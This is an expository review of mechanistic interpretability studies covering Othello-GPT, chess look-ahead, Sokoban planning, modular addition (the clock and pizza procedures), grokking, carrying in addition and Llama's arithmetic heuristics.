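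The stored board also seems to have some internal organisation. A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents (empty, mine or yours). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that has to construct all of these directions from one set of numbers for each square and another for each kind of content. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Most of that saving is weak evidence of organisation, because a square that is neither empty nor mine must be yours, which makes one direction in three redundant. Better evidence comes from plotting the numbers for the 64 squares, which formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, though the training data did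 not describe either.

### Many local rules

The edits show that the network uses its record of the board, but not how it computes the board from the moves or the legal moves from the board. Researchers published an interim study of both steps in 2024, and Singh, Wen and colleagues extended it in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

The easy part of the first step is working out which squares are occupied. The four central squares start full, and any other square is occupied exactly when someone has played there, so the network only needs to pass along which moves have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads do this. A probe applied immediately after these heads could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

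Ownership is harder, and the 2024 team found local rules for it. One neuron in the second layer follows a rule that Singh and colleagues write roughly as: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The four squares lie side by side, and a player who has just taken A4 will often have captured the discs next to it, so the rule is a good guess. But it doesn't check who owned those discs, so it also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine". In those cases later layers correct the mistake, and the network takes longer to reach the right answer.

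When the team applied a probe after every layer, the predicted owner of a square often changed back and forth before settling at around layer 5 (of layers numbered 0 to 7). We would expect this if the network were combining the outputs of many fallible rules. But some of the changes might come from the method, because the team trained the probe on layer 6 and then used it on all the other layers.

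For the second step, the team listed every pattern that can make a move legal. Each consists of an empty square, a run of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, 15 to 18 for each square. The team treated each neuron as an alarm that goes off when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

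Precision is how often a neuron's pattern is present when the neuron fires, and recall is how often the neuron fires when the pattern is present. F1 is high only if both are high. A neuron that fired on every board would have perfect recall, but if its pattern occurred on one board in 20, its precision would be 5% and its F1 score about 0.1.

Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons each scored above 0.99 at detecting a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 alone, these single-move neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to patterns for several moves raised coverage to 90.6%. The scores are for whole groups, so a neuron may detect that one of its patterns is present without distinguishing which one.

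The team also switched these neurons off to see whether they affect the output. In layers 3 to 6, switching off a neuron when one of its patterns was present lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching off a neuron instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%. The team's explanation is that moves in the training games were picked at random from the legal ones, so the ideal prediction gives all legal moves equal probability. Neurons in the last layer may lower move probabilities that earlier layers have raised too much.

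An effect of 1.5% is small for neurons that detect their patterns almost perfectly. Several neurons may do the same job, and switching off one at a time would then understate their importance. Singh and colleagues switched them off in groups. They first fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. For each square, the researchers then switched off all the neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern. The probability of a move on that square fell by 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did.

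The contrast was sharper away from the centre of the board, where the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions with the chosen pattern and 0.8% of positions with the other. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move substantial probability without them.

Singh and colleagues infer that they missed some of the network's mechanisms. A short decision tree fit fewer than half the neurons in layer 5 well. Some of the rest may follow rules with more conditions than four questions can capture, and others may not follow local rules at all. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maar that identified circuits that pass changes of ownership across the board from move to move. These circuits are mild evidence that single-neuron rules do not explain the whole computation.

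The 2024 team also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played. Edge and corner squares are rarely playable early in a game but often playable late, so the move number alone is a useful cue to which squares are playable. The team's best guess was that the network computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics, though it could not rule out that a single compact algorithm operates alongside them.

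### What is stored and how it is computed

The claims that Othello-GPT has a world model and that it uses a bag of heuristics both appear to be largely true, although people sometimes present them as rival accounts of a network. A world model is an internal representation of the state of a domain and how it changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs. The probes and edits provide evidence for the stored state, while the neuron studies concern how the network fills it in and reads from it. A station's departures board can be accurate whether one program tracks every train or dozens of staff phone in reports based on their own rules of thumb.

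Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide evidence that a network's stored board and its method of updating that board can vary separately. They trained single networks on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line, so the same moves can lead to a different board. Directions found with probes for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the board in the variant. A network can therefore use one format for both sets of rules and adjust for the differences elsewhere. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean only the stored state, regardless of how the network updates it.

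The method still affects where errors occur. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network trained on synthetic games gives to illegal moves. The total stays low for most of a game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' 0.01% error rate, which counts only the network's top choice. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the network's activations after a move could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell which rule an illegal move had broken.

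Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board, and that it does so more often as the game goes on. This doesn't fit the account in which the network first computes the board and then uses it to find the moves. Late in the game, most of the board is full and a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" might be enough. But editing the network's stored board still changed its predictions at this stage, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to use both the stored board and a simpler rule.

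Whether any of this counts against Othello-GPT depends on what else it could have done. The obvious compact algorithm starts from the opening position and updates the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot run it. At each layer, the computation for one move can use only earlier layers' results for previous moves. If the board after move 29 is complete at layer 5, the board after move 30 cannot be ready until layer 6, and the board after move 31 cannot be ready until layer 7, which is the last layer because numbering starts at 0. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board this way would take 60 layers, one for each move of the longest possible game.

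Rules that work in parallel from the raw moves, and correct one another over a few layers, may therefore be close to the best procedure available to such a network. A general rule for finding captured lines might not even save computation. The network has to check every square at once, so it would need a separate copy of the rule for each place where a line could be. Othello-GPT is therefore weak evidence that training favours heuristics when a compact algorithm is available to the network.

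The network's size may be another reason it learned local rules. It has 25 million parameters, which is a lot for a game with such simple rules, and the 2024 team suggested that a smaller network might have to learn a more compact method.

### Looking ahead in chess

To keep track of a board, a network has to work out what has already happened, but choosing a good move often depends on what could happen next. A chess program can play fairly well by recognising features of the current position, such as a square from which a knight would attack two pieces at once. To look ahead, a network also has to represent a move that comes later in a line of play, and its current choice has to depend on that representation. Strong play alone doesn't show whether a network is looking ahead or only recognising features of the current position.

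Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like KataGo, Leela normally combines its network with an explicit search through future moves. The researchers removed the search and used only the network, which scores every legal move in a position in one pass through 15 layers. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a single square.

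Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. To exclude puzzles that simple pattern recognition might solve, they discarded any that a smaller, weaker version of the network got right. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, since it might have been following some other line. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, white moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and white then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They call these the first, second and third moves.

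If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, it should store information about the rook's future move somewhere, and h4 is a natural place. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected the full network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

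This result alone might have a simpler explanation. The network could have marked h4 as a dangerous square because of the current arrangement of pieces, without representing any sequence of moves. Two further experiments make that less likely:

- **Consequences of the future move.** Some attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" links each square with the squares that a rook could reach from it. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In a puzzle like the one above, the network would be using what a rook could do from a square where no rook yet stands.
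- **The link back to the present.** One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. That was a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

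These experiments used unusually difficult positions, and the researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in all of them. The sample also contained many sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. The evidence was weaker in the remaining 17%. The opponent's move had no comparable effect, perhaps because it was usually forced. The researchers followed only the best line, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives.

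Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that last question using 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it had evaluated both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe for the seventh was only slightly better than one on a random network. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less so in other puzzles, and some heads behaved differently when checkmate was near. A uniform search procedure would not obviously need such differences, so the network may have several specialised forms of look-ahead, each suited to a familiar kind of sequence.

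### Correct solutions that the network discards

A network that looks ahead may still act on a heuristic. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would choose if stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and only the final output chose the correct move, a knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", about one for every three solved puzzles that met the same standards.

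Repeating the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the future moves of the correct line, and those representations still affected the probability of the right move. The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

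Most of the lost solutions were aggressive. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The late layers gave increasing weight to safety, so the researchers altered the activations to counteract that preference, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Preferring safety is a heuristic, so the chess network seems to contain both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes prevail even when a checkmate is available. (KataGo's explicit search did not always save it from the ring attacks either.)

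### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model for simulating moves. Unlike the Othello and chess networks, this one runs the same computation three times before each move and carries the results forward to the next move.

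Earlier researchers had noticed that this kind of network solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. Planning would explain this, but learned heuristics might too. Bush and colleagues therefore count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For the first condition, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Neither is visible on the board, and the researchers could determine the correct directions only after the network had finished the level. Probes that read the activations for one square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes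 a step was missing.

The evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples. In some levels, the predicted route first ran straight towards a target along a path that would not work, then changed to a longer one that would. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles a known search method. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became more accurate over those rounds. The board did not change during the wait, so a network that recognised the position in a single step would not have improved.

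To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to add a direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the average for edits using random vectors in brackets.

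| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The researchers did not mark the rest of the long route, so the network had to find it. In the examples they show, the whole predicted route changed after the edit, as expected if the network had replanned rather than only changed its first step. The timing during training also fits, since the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

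Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network forming plans in levels unlike those it trained on, such as levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear or disappear partway through. These plans are harder to explain as recognition of familiar positions, although examples do not show how often such plans succeed. The loop may be part of the explanation, because the network can repeat the same step to extend a route for as long as it has time. The chess network has to fit all its look-ahead into 15 layers, and its traces of future moves are already faint by the seventh move.

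## Small networks whose whole procedure has been worked out

The studies of Othello, chess and Sokoban explained parts of what a network does. On a few simpler tasks, researchers have written down a complete procedure, from input to answer, and checked it against the network's parameters. The best-known is modular addition, in which totals wrap round after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

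### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. As with the squares in Othello-GPT, nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. After long training, the network got nearly all the other sums right.

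It does this by placing the numbers around circles and adding their angles. Take 50 + 80, which makes 130 and so wraps round to 17:

1. On one of the network's circles, each number lies 14/113 of a full turn beyond the one before. This puts 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, once whole turns are dropped. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80.
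2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

   sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°. Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and 38.2°. The angle for 17 is 38.2°, so 17 gets the maximum score of 1.

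No step subtracts 113, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to the start by itself.

One circle barely separates 17, which scores 1, from 25, which lies only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles with different spacings and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would total 5 and 25 would total about 1.4.

The formula fits the network closely. A weighted sum of the five scores explains 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single circle explains more than 85% of the variance in the activation. Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3%. When they kept only the five circles' contributions to the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts they removed had mostly been increasing the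 loss. Deleting the directions through which the neurons pass the circles' results to the logits made the network perform worse than random guessing.

The clock procedure, as researchers now call it, is a compact algorithm, since the same three steps solve all 12,769 sums. But it works only for those sums, because the network has no tokens for numbers above 112.

### The same answers by another route

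Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network can also use a circle without adding angles. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, which learned the clock procedure. The other, whose attention they fixed to weight every token equally, learned what they call the pizza procedure.

The pizza procedure starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all equal 1, and their midpoints all lie in the direction of the hour hand at half past twelve. The midpoints for 9 + 4 and 8 + 5, which also equal 1, lie on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network only needs to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

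The clock procedure has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, and an approximation:

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

For 10 + 3 on the dial, the angles are 300° and 90°. Their cosines average 0.25 and their sines average 0.07, a difference of 0.18. Repeating the calculation with both angles turned back by 45° gives 0.09. The point with coordinates (0.18, 0.09) lies at an angle of 27°, and the nearest answer is 1, at 30°.

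The two procedures produce different logits. If *a* and *b* are the numbers, *c* is a possible answer and *w* is the angle between successive numbers, one circle contributes:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On the dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the procedure can't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10.

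Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the networks apart. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the gap between the two numbers in the fixed-attention network, but not in the standard one. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They also measured how the logits responded to small changes in each number's representation. A network that averages its inputs should respond the same way to a change in either number. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

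A single pizza circle is close to a heuristic, because it works for most pairs but fails for those that lie nearly opposite each other. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six. More circles help because pairs that lie opposite each other on one circle lie closer together on another. The network adds up fallible votes, as a bag of heuristics does, but every vote comes from the same short rule applied with a different spacing.

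Attention strength and network width largely determined which of the two procedures a network learned, though some networks may combine them. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The fully explained networks may therefore be unusually tidy.

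The number of algorithms also depends on how much detail their descriptions include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, clock and pizza networks carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information from several cycles.

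### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues' network took time to learn the clock procedure. It quickly got all its training sums right but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

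The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by repeatedly testing the network with only its five circles and then with everything except the circles. The network memorised the training sums for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to use the clock procedure on those sums, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded, but the clock procedure was already largely in place by then.

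*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The explanation depends on weight decay, a part of the training program that pushes parameters towards zero and so favours whichever circuit produces large logits from small parameters. A memorising circuit has to store something for each new example, so as the training set grows it needs larger parameters to produce the same logits, while the parameters of a general circuit can stay the same size. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit needs smaller parameters than the memorising one, and weight decay favours it. The general circuit also takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches later.

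This account predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and Varma and colleagues found both. When they took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a training set well below the critical size, it went back to memorising and its accuracy on new sums collapsed, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partly, reaching 83% accuracy in one example.

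In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity throughout training by compressing it. They rounded its parameters and simplified its matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then recorded the size of the compressed file. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the size rose as networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularisation stayed complex and never generalised.

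The measurement follows a principle for choosing between models of some data, which is to minimise this total:

length of the data once the model is known + length of the model

A lookup table reduces the first term to zero but is as long as the data it replaces, whereas a rule that generates the data can make both terms small.

Beckmann and Queloz treat the fall in complexity as a sign of principled understanding, because a compact circuit seems to replace many separate facts. Accounts of understanding as unification and as compression support this reading. The fall in complexity is also hard to explain if networks only store and match surface patterns.

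This sign is weaker when nobody has examined the circuit. A falling file size shows that a shorter description of the network exists, but not which rule it describes or whether that rule is correct on every input. The training curve shows even less. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with two competing lookup tables, one of which also contained the test answers, so a late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm. Ungrokking also suggests that efficiency, rather than anything like insight, drives the change, since the network loses the rule even when every example it sees still obeys it. But this concerns how a network acquires a rule, and a network might still understand something for as long as it has the rule.

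The measurement has problems too. When DeMoss and colleagues simplified networks by rounding alone, they missed the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay. Even their best compression left the networks too large for the mathematics to guarantee good performance on new sums. A network trained on the 2,554 addition examples would have to shrink to less than a kilobyte to get any such guarantee.

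### Carrying from right to left, answering from left to right

Unlike modular addition on a circle, ordinary addition involves carrying. A language model has the added difficulty of writing the leftmost digit first, when that digit may depend on a carry from the far right. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes one-layer networks that could carry from one column to the next but failed when one carry caused another. One such network was right on about 99% of sums but gave 901 instead of 1,001 for 555 + 446.

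In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They made cascades much more common in the training data than in random sums. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Memorising could not explain this, because there are 10 billion sums of two five-digit numbers and each network saw at most a few million examples.

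The researchers worked out an algorithm from the accurate networks. It sorts columns into those that carry, those that do not, and uncertain ones, whose digits add up to 9. An uncertain column carries only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the units make 13 and produce a carry, while the tens and hundreds both make 9. The tens carry because the units do, and the hundreds carry because the tens do. The network can now write the leading 1, and it then adds the carries to the column totals to get the remaining digits, 0, 0 and 3. It handles borrowing in subtraction the same way, except that a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal.

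An automated search found parts that perform all the required steps, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate networks that had learned addition or both addition and subtraction. The networks differed in which attention head did which job and in how many backups they had. Most networks trained only on subtraction were not accurate enough to qualify. A search for parts that fit a known algorithm might find them by chance, so the researchers also measured faithfulness, which is how much of a network's accuracy the identified parts reproduce by themselves. In a five-digit network, the 48 identified parts, out of 152, reproduced 94% of the full accuracy, whereas 48 random parts reproduced none.

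The same test showed that their account of subtraction was incomplete. In a six-digit network that did both operations, the parts they had identified preserved only about half the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and less on those with negative answers. The missing parts were heads that could substitute for one another, so removing any one of them had made little difference. Restoring about ten brought accuracy back to at least 94% of normal. The researchers also confirmed by patching that changing one decisive carry alters exactly the digits it should, but only in four networks.

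### Combining shuffles

The carry algorithm works because a network can combine columns whose carries are not yet determined. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a similar method in language models that track shuffled objects. They trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to output the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles.

A network that applied one shuffle per layer would need 100 layers for 100 shuffles, and Othello-GPT faces a similar problem in updating its board. But two neighbouring shuffles can always be combined into one, whatever order the objects start in. A network can therefore merge neighbours in one layer, merge the results in the next, and cover 100 shuffles in seven layers. Some of the models appeared to do this. Patching and probing showed that each layer in these models handled sequences about twice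 as long as the layer before. The researchers found no evidence that any model worked through the shuffles one by one.

Other models narrowed down the answer first. Any shuffle can be made from a series of swaps, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. Counting the odd shuffles in a sequence shows whether the whole sequence is even or odd (its parity), which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models had attention heads that focused on the odd shuffles, and probes could recover the sequence's parity from early layers. The models then worked out the rest of the answer by merging shuffles, but less reliably. Li and colleagues call this parity check a heuristic, though it rules out only wrong answers when a model computes it correctly.

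Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones. The models that used only merging generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those that used parity. The models that used parity often still got the even-or-odd result right at lengths where they got the full order wrong, so their errors showed which method they used.

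Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. The model's design and starting parameters generally mattered more than its size. Teaching Pythia models to predict parity first also influenced the choice, making them use parity later. The researchers caution that their tests check for features the methods must have, which another mechanism might share.

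### How short a proof can be

Researchers disagree about how complete a description has to be before it counts as an explanation of a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a description by using it to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The description is then measured by how high the guaranteed accuracy is and how much computation the proof takes.

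Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number that receives the most. One can prove how accurate a network is without understanding how it works by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

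A more efficient proof separates the network into the path that directs attention, the path that copies, and a direct path from input to output. This let the researchers prove that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers, so they needed far fewer checks. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, such as treating attention as if it depended only on the size of the numbers. The researchers have to assume the worst case wherever their description of the network leaves something out.

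| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the three paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use simplified descriptions of the paths (best version) | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy far below the networks' true 99.92%, and some versions guarantee almost nothing. The gap reflects how much the description misses about the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks whose attention followed the simplified pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. The method also separates algorithms from lookup tables, because if a network stored 16.8 million answers with no pattern among them, nobody could prove it right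 without checking every one.

Small errors are the main obstacle to short proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, though the actual combined error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. In a network with many layers, this could make short proofs impossible even if the main procedure were clear.

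### Beyond small networks

All these researchers chose tasks with known exact rules, and most trained each network only on its task. Quirke and colleagues also added hard cases to the training data after early versions got them wrong. These conditions favour a clean algorithm, but a general language model has to learn arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text, using parameters that serve many other purposes. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits on harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm carries over to large models.

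Some of the findings extend beyond the original networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also groks modular addition, using repeating waves and trigonometric identities much as the clock procedure does. Li and colleagues found merging in models that had already trained on ordinary text, but only after further training on shuffles. In theory, a method for tracking shuffles of five objects could solve many other problems that involve tracking changes, but Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use it to follow a story or a piece of code. Easier methods may be enough for many of these problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into several levels of difficulty, and the simplest problems involve only values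 that never change once set.

Language models also seem to use something like the clock procedure for ordinary addition, but researchers disagree about how much it contributes to the models' answers.

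## How language models add numbers, and why accounts differ

Three studies of closely related Llama models describe addition differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in Llama 3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a version of the clock procedure in three models, including Llama 3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced much of the computation in Llama 3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons form groups, each of which follows a different repeating pattern in the numbers.

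These Llama models have a single token for each whole number up to 999. The researchers asked for answers without written working, so the model had to produce a number such as 158 in one step. The experiments therefore tested something like mental arithmetic, and the results may not hold for a model that writes out a sum column by column.

### A bag of heuristics in Llama 3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. To find the circuit, they patched in activations from a different problem, one component at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the right answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication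 needed 20.

They tested the circuit with the faithfulness measure introduced earlier, which has this formula:

F(*c*) = [NL(*c*) − NL(∅)] / [NL(*M*) − NL(∅)]

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, *c* is the circuit, *M* is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every component fixed at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations and lowest on multiplication, at 0.90.

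Nikankin and colleagues use the ratio as a stand-in for accuracy, but it measures how close the right answer's logit comes to the highest logit, so a score of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right. If NL(∅) is 0.5, for example, a faithfulness of 0.96 corresponds to an NL of 0.98. A circuit that gave the right answer a logit of 19.6 and a wrong answer a logit of 20 would have that NL, but it would output the wrong answer.

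Most neurons in the later layers hardly matter for arithmetic. When the researchers kept only 200 per layer, about 1.5%, faithfulness stayed high. Some neurons matter for only one operation, so they chose a separate set for each, with 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. Their automatic matching procedure assigned 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic:

- a range, such as results between 150 and 180
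- a remainder, such as a first number that leaves 2 when divided by 5
- a digit pattern, such as results whose tens digit is 6
- two identical numbers
- for division, a small set of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7

The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each neuron has many chances to match a heuristic. The remainder type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, and the procedure can apply them to either number or to the result. The case for the heuristics depends more on two ablation experiments.

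In one experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a heuristic, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on problems that did not fit. The researchers say accuracy did not fall further because several other heuristics still support the right answer, and because some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their heuristic.

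In the other experiment, they took a single problem, listed the heuristics that should apply to it, and switched off the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem depends on. A label could do this without describing exactly what its neuron computes, as long as it is roughly right about which problems the neuron helps with.

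To find out why the model makes mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems had more neurons with relevant heuristics on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer. This suggests that the model fails because its heuristics add too little to the right answer's logit in total, rather than because too few of them apply.

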